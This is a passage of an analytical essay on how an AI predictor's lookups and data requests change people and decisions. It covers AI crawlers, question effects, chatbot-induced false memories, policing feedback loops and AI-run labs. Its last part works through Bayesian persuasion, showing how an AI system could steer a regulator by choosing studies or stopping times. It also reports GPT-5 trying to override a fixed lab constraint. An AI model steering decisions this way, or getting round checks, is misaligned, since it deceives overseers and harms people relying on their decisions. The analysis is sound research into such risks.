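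Experiments also failed to find front-running. According to ICANN's *Results of Domain Name Front Running Study* (2009), the security researcher Benjamin Edelman ran more than 600 tests over ten months and found none. Edelman acknowledged, in remarks that Out-Law reported, that his method could not prove that front-running never happened. Coull and colleagues thought that a registrar could easily have recognised and ignored Edelman's randomly generated names, so they generated attractive ones from popular Google searches. Between December 2009 and February 2010 they looked up 16,635 available names on the sites of 19 registrars and held back another 43,629 for comparison. Buyers later registered 23 of the names that had been looked up (0.14 per cent) and 50 of those held back (0.11 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant for any registrar.

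Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to the deletion test, because it compares names that someone looked up with similar names that nobody looked up. However, it could detect only fairly frequent front-running. Each registrar received about 875 names on average, and someone would have bought roughly one of those anyway, so the study would have missed a registrar that took one looked-up name in a thousand. Coull and colleagues add that registrars could hide the practice behind subsidiaries. By then ICANN had also begun charging for excessive cancellations, which made it more expensive to act on a weak signal.

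### How websites have responded to AI crawlers

The largest current case is the reaction of website owners to AI companies' crawlers, programs that fetch web pages in bulk. Many owners have tried to shut them out, either by listing unwelcome crawlers in a robots.txt file, which crawlers can ignore, or by blocking them at the server. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the robots.txt files of the million most popular websites in August and September 2025. It found that 10.6 per cent of the sites disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot from the entire site and 9.1 per cent disallowed Anthropic's ClaudeBot, compared with 4.0 per cent for the crawler behind Google Search. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports a wider gap for the period from July 2025 to January 2026, with nearly seven times as many sites blocking AI crawlers as traditional search crawlers.

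Website owners had a reason to treat search engines and AI crawlers differently. Search engines send visitors back to the sites they read, while AI systems often answer the user directly. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* estimated that in July 2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 38,000 pages for each visitor Anthropic sent to a website, down from 286,000 in January. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, has also made blocking easy. In September 2024 it introduced a one-click option, which it says more than a million customers chose. In July 2025 it began asking the owner of every new site whether to let AI crawlers in.

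It is harder to tell how many owners acted because of what they saw in their own logs. The share of sites that refuse GPTBot began to rise after OpenAI announced the crawler in the summer of 2023, and an owner could have responded to the announcement without opening a log. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75 per cent of the top news publishers had blocked AI crawlers, starting in mid-2023. They could date each decision from old copies of robots.txt but could not see what had prompted it. Compared with retail sites, the publishers' pages also gained 68 per cent more interactive elements, which are harder for language models to copy than text, while the amount of text did not grow faster.

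Using the different dates on which publishers blocked the crawlers, Zhao and Berman estimated that blocking reduced weekly visits by about 7 per cent within six weeks. A panel that recorded only human browsing showed a similar but less precise fall, so human visits probably fell too. Some publishers let the crawlers back in during 2024.

Museums, libraries and archives give clearer evidence of a reaction to the traffic itself. In *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, Weinberg (2025) surveyed 43 institutions with online collections. Traffic had recently risen at 39 of them, and 27 blamed bots gathering data to train AI. Some collections had gone offline under the load. Weinberg warns that institutions with problems were more likely to answer the survey. Institutions responded with firewall rules that blocked particular addresses, countries or programs. Such defences can also affect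 other readers. Knowledgespeak reports that when research repositories restricted access by machines, some accidentally shut out scholarly indexing services.

People can react in these ways without inferring what the system suspected, as the nurse did. A librarian may object to a bot because it crashed the server, and a publisher because it could lose readers, whatever pages the bot opened. But publishers do draw inferences from what crawlers read when they negotiate prices. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, describe how publishers used Cloudflare's data on which AI companies were trying to read their sites, how often, and which pages they wanted most. Publishers learned from this data which of their pages were valuable, and used it to ask for more money in licensing talks. All three writers work for Cloudflare, which sells the data, and the more than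 50 licensing deals they mention go back to 2023, before many of its tools existed. Their account is good evidence that some publishers used the data, but not of how much it raised the price.

The responses have since become partly automatic. Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare would by default block training crawlers and AI agents from pages with advertisements on new sites, but still allow search crawlers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that the defaults also apply to existing free customers who have never changed their settings. Under Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), which began testing on 30 September, AI companies report when they use a publisher's content and Cloudflare bills them for it.

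Lee and Becker's "agent" category covers automated visits on a person's behalf, usually in real time. A predictor that opened web pages to answer the regulator's question would probably belong in it. Some pages would be closed to it because of what earlier systems had read, so the web it learns from has already been shaped in part by reactions to machine reading.

### Unread logs and routine reads

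However, most logs probably go unread. Few of the institutions in Weinberg's survey were tracking bots before a crisis, and many noticed the growth in traffic only when their collections went offline. An institution that can overlook enough traffic to crash its website will easily overlook one predictor opening a few dozen files.

An alert could draw attention to the files, but hospital staff already receive many automated warnings and learn to dismiss the kinds that rarely matter. If a predictor opens the liver files as a routine check 90 per cent of the time, an alert for each opening would sound for 92 per cent of drugs and justify raising the estimate by only one point. Staff could reasonably ignore that alert, but they may keep ignoring it after an update makes the predictor more selective. They may also react strongly to a different alert whose base rate they don't know.

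If people rarely notice reads, the average effect of a read is small, though the reads they do notice can have a large effect. Suppose staff notice 5 reads in 100, and noticing one raises the chance that they order a liver test from 10 to 30 per cent. Averaged over all reads, the increase is one percentage point. An experiment that randomized the reads would need about 15,000 occasions with the read and 15,000 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If staff noticed every read, about 60 of each would be enough. A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that the screen is harmless, particularly if the few people who watch it closely are the ones who decide what to prescribe.

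None of these studies observed operators watching a predictor's reads while they waited for its answer. A direct test could give hospital staff the same cases and final answers, and vary only whether they first saw the full log, a weekly count or nothing. Asking for their estimates before and after the answer would show whether the reads changed those estimates and whether staff then counted the evidence twice. Telling some of them that the predictor opens liver files for most drugs would show whether they discount routine reads as much as they should under Bayes' rule. The test would have to last for weeks, because people who study a new screen on the first day may stop looking at it within a month.

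## How asking people for data changes what they do and believe

People may never read the log of a predictor's lookups, but someone has to act on a data request for it to produce any data. Suppose the predictor has few blood results from patients who have taken the drug for more than a year, so it asks the hospital to test 400 of them. A doctor agrees to the study, a nurse calls the patients, and the laboratory postpones other work. The patients hear that the regulator wants to know about their livers. Some drink less alcohol, some search the web for the drug's name, and a few stop taking it. The predictor receives the results weeks later and updates its probability.

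Under the deletion test, this request must affect both the staff and the patients, because without it nobody would have phoned. The important questions are how large the effects are and how much they depend on what the predictor asks and whom it asks.

### Choosing the most informative request

Active learning methods let a system choose its own training data. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Users assemble a pool of unlabelled examples, the system picks the one whose label would be most informative, a person labels it, and the process repeats. Optimal experimental design extends this to cases where the system can construct a new example, such as an experiment nobody has run.

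A standard measure of "most informative" is expected information gain. Let Y be the thing the predictor wants to know, d a possible request and a the answer. If H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for choices of reads, then

EIG(d) = H(Y) − Σₐ P(a | d) H(Y | a, d).

The first term is the uncertainty before the request, and the second is the average uncertainty after it, weighted by how likely each answer is. With natural logarithms, these are also the expected log losses of an honest predictor before and after the answer. The laboratory records in the earlier example reduced the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.31, so their expected information gain was 0.19.

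The predictor can compare requests in the same way. Suppose that blood tests on 400 patients would have a 90 per cent chance of looking worrying if the drug is harmful and a 5 per cent chance if it is not. For telephone interviews about symptoms, the chances would be 60 and 20 per cent. The blood tests have a gain of 0.30 and the interviews 0.06, so the predictor should ask for the blood tests.

A designer can subtract a penalty for asking from the gain. Li and colleagues define an objective that does this by trading accuracy against a user's effort, such as the number of words typed. A hospital might count nurses' hours. But neither penalty includes changes in what people do afterwards.

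The usual calculation also assumes that the request leaves Y alone:

P(Y = y | d) = P(Y = y), for every request d.

Unlike a rock sample, a patient can change in response to a question. Suppose a drug injures 3 per cent of patients who drink and 1 per cent of those who don't, and half of all patients drink. The overall rate is 2 per cent. If a study asks about alcohol and a fifth of the drinkers stop as a result, the rate among patients in the study falls to 1.8 per cent. The question prevents two injuries per thousand patients in the study, but the regulator gets a figure that is a tenth too low for patients who weren't asked.

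Medical researchers often make the same assumption. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) point out in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* that the usual trial methods assume measurements don't change later outcomes, or at least change them equally in every group.

### Asking about a behaviour

Asking people about a behaviour alters how likely they are to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) give an example in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*. Researchers asked students about their intentions to exercise, and two months later 26 per cent reported exercising, compared with 14 per cent of those who were not asked.

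Most effects are much smaller. Wood and colleagues pooled 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Studies that find no effect often stay unpublished, which inflates such averages. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.15.

Miles and colleagues found an even lower average effect, 0.06 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). They included only randomized trials with health-related outcomes, 43 in all, with about 104,000 participants. Only six of the trials had registered their plans in advance, a practice that makes disappointing results harder to hide. Those six contained more than half of the participants, and their average effect was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), compared with 0.09 for the other 37.

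If 10 per cent of the hospital's patients would book a liver check without prompting, a standard conversion from these effect sizes to odds gives the following.

| Estimate | Effect size | Patients who book a check after a question about it |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all tests | 0.24 | 14.7% |
| Wood and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 0.15 | 12.7% |
| Miles and colleagues, all 43 trials | 0.06 | 11.0% |
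| Miles and colleagues, six preregistered trials | −0.02 | 9.7% |

Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably real but small and inconsistent, though they accept that publication bias might explain it. I think the preregistered trials are the best guide to a questionnaire's average effect, and their results are compatible with no effect.

The effect may still be larger than average in particular cases. In the same review, questions about flossing had an effect of 0.50 and questions about physical activity 0.21, although both figures come from older trials. Eight trials on drinking, the behavior that matters most in the liver example, averaged 0.03. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites one study in which questions about drinking cut consumption by 18 per cent a year later, but that result looks exceptional next to the average.

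Nobody knows exactly why the effect occurs. A question might bring an existing attitude to mind, make people uncomfortable about falling short of their own standards, or lead them to rehearse the behaviour mentally. Wood and colleagues tested these explanations and found little support for any of them. Without an explanation, it is hard to choose a question for its effect on behaviour. However, a system with records of many past questions and what people did next could still learn which questions change behaviour.

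The predictor's blood tests might also affect people more than a questionnaire does. Miles and colleagues excluded studies of objective measurements such as blood pressure monitoring, so their averages don't cover the effect of having blood drawn at a hospital. A patient who hears that the regulator is studying liver injury also learns something new about the drug, whereas most of these questionnaires asked people about their own habits and intentions.

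### Leading questions and memory

A question can also change what people remember. In Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 200 participants watched a two-and-a-half-minute silent video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The other three groups first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

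One group answered these questions in a written survey, and another answered them to a scripted chatbot. For the last group, a language model also responded to each answer, following instructions to agree with it and reinforce it. When a participant confirmed that there was a camera, for example, the chatbot praised the answer and explained how useful the footage of the car would be.

| Type of questioning | Misleading details remembered as true, same day | A week later |
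|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five details, averaged over participants. On the same day, the survey's misleading wording alone added 11 percentage points. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so talking to a machine apparently made little difference in itself. The chatbot's agreement added about another 10 points. A week later, the gap between the agreeing chatbot and no questioning had narrowed from 26 points to 16, because people who had not been questioned now made more mistakes.

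Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment directly. An overlapping team tested chatbots that slipped false details into conversations with 180 participants in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025). Misleading chatbots again produced the most false memories. They also reduced people's confidence in their accurate memories, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. The underlying effect predates chatbots. *The misinformation effect* (2026) replicated a 1978 experiment on it and found it robust, but attributed part of it to participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

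Changing a detail of a memory is also easier than inventing an event. In one experiment, researchers tried to persuade adults that they had got lost in a shopping mall as children. A 2023 replication reported false memories in 35 per cent of participants, but Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* describes a reanalysis in which none of them had formed a fully false memory of the event.

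Answering simple questions about an event soon afterward can improve memory of it. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) describes an experiment in which 90 people witnessed a mock event. Ten minutes later, a third of them answered a chatbot's simple, systematic questions about it, a third answered a person's, and the rest answered none. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled an average of 57 correct details, the group questioned by a person recalled 52, and the group with no early interview recalled 38. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the groups.

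So even a well-written request changes the person who answers it, in this case for the better. A request becomes risky when it presupposes the predictor's hypothesis. For example, "When did your skin turn yellow?" assumes jaundice. A more neutral question is "Have you noticed any changes since you started the tablets?" If the first question wrongly persuades a few patients that they had jaundice, their answers will raise the predictor's estimate, and they may repeat the error to their doctors.

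### Requests that keep returning to the same places

A request also sends people somewhere, and where they go affects what they find. The best-known example is predictive policing, in which each patrol is in effect a data request. Software uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol, the officers record the crimes they discover, and those records go back into the software.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for area A and black balls for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits that area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn and crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the probability that the next new ball belongs to A is

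n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

A correct estimate would depend only on the crime rates, but this probability also depends on the number of balls, which reflects where the officer has already been. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the urn settles on a random split influenced by the balls it started with, so the split never shows that the rates are equal. If a visit finds crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent in B, the officer ends up going only to B, although a split in proportion to crime would be about 48 to 52.

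Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the first should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but the urn model converged on sending all of them to that area. They then simulated PredPol, a commercial program, and its allocations varied widely from run to run without settling on the correct rates.

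Their correction discards some of the records. If officers make 90 per cent of their visits to A and 10 per cent to B, the software drops 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. If crime rates are equal, this leaves equal numbers of records from each, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In the simulations, the corrected urn found the true rates and PredPol's estimates fluctuated around them. But in the example above, the software discards 82 per cent of the records. An alternative from survey statistics keeps them all and gives less weight to records from places that officers visit often.

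Data that arrive without a patrol, such as residents' reports, also help. If these reports carry half the weight in the 10 and 11 per cent example, the model's formula gives A 46.4 per cent of visits, close to the correct 47.6. The error grows as the difference between crime rates grows, which is also when predictions are most useful. All these results assume that discovered and reported crimes track the true rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false and that their correction might then fail.

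The correction also fixes only the records. When every patrol goes to one area, the resulting stops and arrests happen there too, and dropping an arrest from the dataset doesn't undo it. Better estimates would spread later patrols more evenly, but the model holds crime constant and doesn't measure how patrols affect residents.

A predictor could create the same loop between two hospitals with identical rates of liver injury. If it requests nine times as many tests at the first hospital as at the second, the first will find about nine times as many cases, and its patients will undergo more follow-up scans and biopsies. Choosing requests by expected information gain would give some protection, because the predictor would tend to return to the hospital whose injury rate was more uncertain. But it would need to account for how many tests it had requested at each hospital, and the urn does not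 account for the number of visits.

### How far AI systems now set the work

AI systems already choose large numbers of experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues), OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and robots at Ginkgo Bioworks tested them. The robots ran 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best mixture cut the cost of the protein to 40 per cent below the previous record.

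Software did most of the approving by checking that each plate followed the required layout and used available ingredients in permitted amounts. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, ranked the designs that passed. In the next two, the designs weren't ranked. In the last, they were ranked by grading GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric that human experts had written. There were about 160 mixtures a day, and a scientist who spent five minutes on each would have needed about 2,460 hours in total, more than a working year.

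The checks caught nearly everything, but two flawed plates got through. In one, GPT-5 had tried to override a fixed volume of buffer to make room for other ingredients. Ginkgo's staff tightened the check afterwards.

People still prepared and loaded the materials and wrote the robots' protocols. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) likewise says that improving protocols and handling materials required human oversight. But GPT-5 also influenced the staff's work through its laboratory notes. After it criticised the variation between repeated tests, they changed several stock solutions. It also suggested so many new ingredients that they asked it to rank them. They then bought those they could find, but most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale.

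Other laboratories keep people closer to each decision. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Google agent that designs molecules, runs tests on a robot and revises its plans, while researchers review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that picks questions about yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results with minimal human intervention.

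These laboratories test protein mixtures or yeast cultures, which can't infer from a question what answer is expected. The assumption behind expected information gain is therefore fairly safe there, and the people the requests affect are mainly staff. AI interviewers are different because they get their data from people.

It is unclear how common such interviewers are, but researchers have tried several ways of controlling them. In Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, a researcher supplied an outline and the system conducted the interview by itself in real time. *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) gave a human interviewer more control. A language model proposed one to three follow-up questions, and the interviewer decided whether and when to ask one.

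Approving an interview outline still leaves much of the wording to the system. *LLMREI* (2025) tested a language model that interviews people about the software they need, and about half of its questions depended strongly on earlier answers. Some introduced new ideas, such as asking whether the person would like appointment reminders or a loyalty programme. Someone who says yes to a loyalty programme may have already wanted one, or may want one only because the question came up. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) put its fixed follow-up questions after the moral dilemmas people were asked to decide, so that the questions could not affect the decisions.

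### What good questions are worth

Letting a system ask questions can help considerably. In a method Li and colleagues call generative active task elicitation (GATE), the language model GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes and then predicted their judgements on new cases. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses are valid. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples.

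Li and colleagues scored each method by how much probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answers, and how quickly that probability rose. Open-ended questions did better than the other methods for articles and email addresses, and about as well as a written description for the moral cases. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so. Each method was tested on only 20 to 30 people per subject.

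In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) also checked whether the questions had changed people's preferences. They compared the share of participants who said yes to each test case after GPT-4's questions with the share among those who had only written a description. The shares were similar, and they saw no sign of a shift. But with groups of this size, chance would typically move the difference on a single case by about 12 percentage points. The comparison could therefore rule out a large, consistent shift, but not effects as small as those in the trials of the question-behaviour effect.

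Participants also reported that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. Li and colleagues count this as a benefit, but it is also a change in the participants. One person wrote in a description that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one ending in ".edu". If people haven't fully worked out what they want, a good question may help them decide, and the predictor then can't treat the answer as a preference they already had.

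### Refusing, rewording and asking why

A person, unlike a database, can refuse a request for data. The doctor may decide that 400 blood tests are not worth the trouble, and any of the patients may decline. Refusals limit what a predictor can do through requests, but they can also distort the data, because patients who already worry about their livers may be more willing to take part.

A nurse can also reword a request, replacing the question about yellow skin with the neutral one. The nurse then has to record the new wording, or the predictor will interpret the answers as replies to the original question.

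Asking why the predictor wants the data is a useful check, because a request with no good scientific reason may have been chosen for some other purpose. But an honest explanation can also influence people. If the nurse learns that the predictor puts the risk of harm at 20 per cent, the patients may hear about it too. The hospital could give the full reason to a review committee and only a neutral description to the staff who see patients. Those staff couldn't then judge the purpose of a request, so the committee would have to.

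These checks work best on requests that look odd on their own. Each test in the two-hospital example would seem sensible, and only someone who compared the totals would notice that nine in ten went to the same place. The committee would therefore need a record of all the requests, and there would have to be few enough for its members to read.

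## Steering decisions by choosing which true facts to look up

The predictor can change what the regulator does by choosing what to look up, even if it publishes everything it finds and the committee blocks every question that would change a patient's behaviour or memory. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, and the standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011).

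### The prosecutor's investigation

In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a prosecutor and a judge both think there is a 30 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt reaches 50 per cent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law requires the prosecutor to report everything the investigation finds, but the prosecutor decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness.

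With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor can win more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It points to guilt in 60 per cent of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. So the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that 70 per cent are innocent. The judge reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

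No investigation could win more convictions. Whatever the prosecutor looks into, the judge's estimates of the probability of guilt must average to the starting probability p. Every conviction needs an estimate of at least the threshold t, so t × P(conviction) can't exceed p. The highest possible conviction rate is therefore p/t, or 0.3/0.5 = 60 per cent. The prosecutor reaches this limit because the judge is certain of innocence in every acquittal and has an estimate of exactly t in every conviction.

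The prosecutor gains because the judge must either convict or acquit. Evidence of innocence does the prosecutor no harm, since the judge would have acquitted anyway, while evidence of guilt can change the verdict. If the judge were willing to convict at a 30 per cent chance of guilt, the prosecutor would gain nothing by investigating.

### Two studies with the same loss

The same numbers apply to the liver drug. Suppose the probability of harm now starts at 30 per cent, and the regulator suspends the drug if the predictor answers 50 per cent or more. The predictor has time for one study.

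Study A searches laboratory records for an excess of abnormal liver tests. It flags every harmful drug, but also 3/7 of harmless ones, because alcohol and other medicines cause abnormal tests too. Study B searches biopsy reports for a pattern of damage that only a harmful drug produces. It flags no harmless drugs, but only 6/13 of harmful ones.

For study A,

P(flag) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(harm | flag) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

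P(harm | no flag) = 0.

For study B,

P(flag) = 0.3 × 6/13 = 0.138

P(harm | flag) = 1

P(harm | no flag) = (0.3 × 7/13) / 0.862 = 0.1875.

As before, an honest predictor's expected log loss is the entropy of its answer, which in bits is H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). One bit is 0.69 of the units in the earlier tables. H(0.5) is 1, H(0.1875) is 0.696, and H is zero when the predictor is certain. The expected losses are therefore

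Study A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.600 bits

Study B: 0.138 × 0 + 0.862 × 0.696 = 0.600 bits.

B's loss is 0.5998 to four decimal places. If B found the pattern for 46.13 per cent of harmful drugs instead of 46.15 per cent, the two losses would be equal.

| Study | Probability of harm after a flag | Probability of harm after no flag | Expected loss (bits) | How often the regulator suspends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
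| None | – | – | 0.88 | 0% |
| A | 50% | 0% | 0.60 | 60% |
| B | 100% | 19% | 0.60 | 14% |
| Complete | 100% | 0% | 0 | 30% |

Reading A or B gives the predictor almost the same loss, yet the regulator suspends the drug more than four times as often after A. Both results are true, and the predictor reports an honest probability after each. Someone trying to influence the decision would choose A to get the drug off the market or B to keep it there. This doesn't settle whether a trained predictor would have any reason to prefer one of them.

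The studies also differ in how much they help the regulator. After A, half of the suspensions are mistakes, and the regulator makes the right decision 70 per cent of the time, no more often than if it never suspended anything. After B, the decision is right 84 per cent of the time. Log loss doesn't reflect this difference, because certainty improves the score whether or not it changes the decision. Much of what A provides is certainty that a drug is harmless when the regulator would have left it on sale anyway.

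A small change to A makes an even bigger difference. If A flagged 44 per cent of harmless drugs instead of 42.9, a flag would raise the probability of harm only to 49.3 per cent, and the regulator would never suspend. The expected loss would be 0.61 bits. A steerer who aimed exactly at the threshold would therefore need to know its exact value. But a steerer could leave a margin for error without losing much influence. If the study flagged 35 per cent of harmless drugs, a flag would mean a 55 per cent chance of harm, and the regulator would still suspend 54.5 per cent of the time.

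### How much room a low loss leaves

The complete study in the last row of the table limits the argument. It has zero loss, so a predictor that minimizes its final-answer loss would choose it over both A and B whenever it is available. Running both A and B also gives a lower loss than running either alone. If their errors are independent, the loss is 0.43 bits and the regulator suspends 14 per cent of the time.

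There is a general limit for a regulator with a 50 per cent threshold. When the honest probability of harm is q, the regulator makes the wrong decision with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller, and this is never more than H(q)/2. If L is the expected loss in bits, averaging over all the possible results gives

|P(suspend) − P(harm)| ≤ P(wrong decision) ≤ L/2.

With a loss of 0.60 bits and a 30 per cent chance of harm, the suspension rate must lie between 0 and 60 per cent. Study A is at the top of this range, and the version that flags slightly more harmless drugs is at the bottom. With a loss of 0.1 bits, the range shrinks to between 25 and 35 per cent. A more accurate predictor therefore has less room to steer decisions, whatever its motives.

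Complete studies are rare. An injury that takes ten years to develop won't show up in five years of records, and a hospital can afford only so many blood tests. Bardhi (2018) models the usual situation, in which someone evaluates a complex project by examining a few of its many attributes. The attributes are correlated, so examining one also gives information about similar ones. A drug's effects are likewise correlated across patients' ages, doses and illnesses. A predictor that can check only a few of these combinations has to choose which ones, and it can steer decisions most on questions where the evidence will remain poor whatever it reads.

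### Stopping at a convenient moment

A steerer can influence a decision without a study as lopsided as A. In *A Theory of Influence* (2005), later published as *Influence through ignorance* (2007), Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo showed that controlling when evidence collection ends is enough. In their model, a "leader" with no private knowledge can gather evidence for free and stop at any time. Everyone sees each piece of evidence as it arrives. When the leader stops, someone else makes a decision based on the evidence so far.

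Suppose the predictor reads patient files one at a time and publishes an updated probability of harm after each. A steerer who wanted the drug suspended would stop as soon as the probability reached 50 per cent, and would otherwise keep reading until the drug was almost certainly harmless. If the probability starts at p and the steerer stops on reaching either a high value p_H or a low value p_L, the chance of reaching the high value first is

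q = (p − p_L) / (p_H − p_L).

Honest probabilities don't drift up or down on average, so the starting value must equal the weighted average of the two end points: p = q p_H + (1 − q) p_L. Solving for q gives the formula. With p = 0.3, p_H = 0.5 and p_L close to 0, q is about 0.6.

Study A produced the same suspension rate. Brocas and Carrillo also give the chance of suspension separately for each state of the world. For a harmless drug it is q(1 − p_H)/(1 − p) = 0.6 × 0.5/0.7 = 3/7, the same share of harmless drugs that A flagged. So reading a series of perfectly balanced files and stopping at a convenient moment has the same effect as a study that raises many false alarms.

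If each file moves the probability only slightly, how informative the files are affects how long the process takes but not the chance of success. Larger steps can overshoot the threshold, which lowers that chance. If the probability tended to jump from below 50 per cent to 60, the steerer would succeed half the time instead of 60 per cent. The success rate would also drop to half if the steerer gave up when the probability fell to 10 per cent.

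A steerer can sometimes do better by accepting a weaker action than the one it most wants. Suppose the regulator adds a warning label at 20 per cent and suspends the drug at 50. Brocas and Carrillo's result implies that the steerer should stop at 20 per cent if a label is worth more than 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent, as much to it as a suspension. The regulator would then suspend the drug a third of the time and label it the other two-thirds.

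Researchers doing ordinary studies can also steer decisions by choosing what to investigate. *Too much information?* (2008), a news release about the work, describes a drug company that must publish all its findings. If early trials show no short-term side effects, the company may decide against follow-up trials and still have published everything it found.

Brocas, Carrillo and the economist Thomas Palfrey tested how well people do this in *Information Gatekeepers* (2012). In the laboratory game, two opponents could each pay for public evidence about an unknown fact in order to influence a decision. Players departed from the theory's predictions about when to buy more evidence and when to stop only 15 per cent of the time. They bought too much evidence at a rate of 39 per cent and too little at a rate of 8 per cent. These rates presumably refer to different occasions, since players could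 buy too much only when they should have stopped under the theory. As predicted, players bought more evidence when it was cheap for them and when it was expensive for their opponents. They improved little over 40 rounds.

People can control a flow of evidence strategically without much practice. Their most common mistake in the experiment was revealing too much, which probably helps the decision-maker. But each player had an opponent and had to pay for evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how well someone would do with no opponent and free evidence.

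### When the chooser already knows something

Brocas and Carrillo distinguish between withholding information and not looking for it. When a leader has seen a result and keeps quiet, the silence suggests that the result was unfavourable. But others learn nothing about the facts from a leader's decision to stop looking if they have seen everything the leader has.

A predictor has often read something before it chooses a study, so the choice itself can be informative. Suppose it has already read the doctors' reports of side effects from the earlier example, which look worrying for 80 per cent of harmful drugs and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Worrying reports raise the probability of harm from 30 per cent to 77 per cent, and reassuring ones lower it to 9 per cent. Suppose also that the regulator sees the study and its result, but not the reports or the predictor's probability.

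If the regulator infers nothing from the choice of study, a steerer who wants a suspension does best by choosing A, whatever the reports contain. A leads to suspension 87 per cent of the time after worrying reports and 48 per cent after reassuring ones, compared with 77 and 9 per cent for a complete study. But the regulator may suspect that anyone who picks A has seen reassuring reports. A flag from A would then raise the estimate only from 9 to 18 per cent, and the steerer would do better with the complete study after either kind of report.

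Both outcomes are stable. In the trusting one, the steerer always picks A, so the choice really does reveal nothing. In the suspicious one, nobody picks A, so nothing contradicts the suspicion. Using the theory to predict how much a regulator will learn from the choice of a study therefore requires an assumption about what the regulator expects.

A predictor that publishes its honest probability can't keep the reports secret in this way, because that probability already takes them into account. This limits the steering but doesn't end it. If the reports were worrying, a steerer could stop at once, with the probability at 77 per cent. If they were reassuring, it could keep reading and reach 50 per cent about 17 times in 100. Overall, the regulator would suspend 43 per cent of drugs, although only 30 per cent are harmful. A steerer that started from a probability of 30 per cent and controlled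 all the evidence could get 60 per cent suspended.

### Why average beliefs don't settle the matter

There is an obvious objection to all this. Someone who updates beliefs correctly can't expect a piece of evidence to move them in a particular direction. If e stands for the possible results of a study, then

Σₑ P(e) P(harm | e) = P(harm).

This is known as conservation of expected evidence. It holds for study A, where 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, and for study B, where 0.138 × 1 + 0.862 × 0.1875 = 0.3. The choice of questions may still steer a Bayesian regulator's decisions, even though it can't make the regulator more worried on average.

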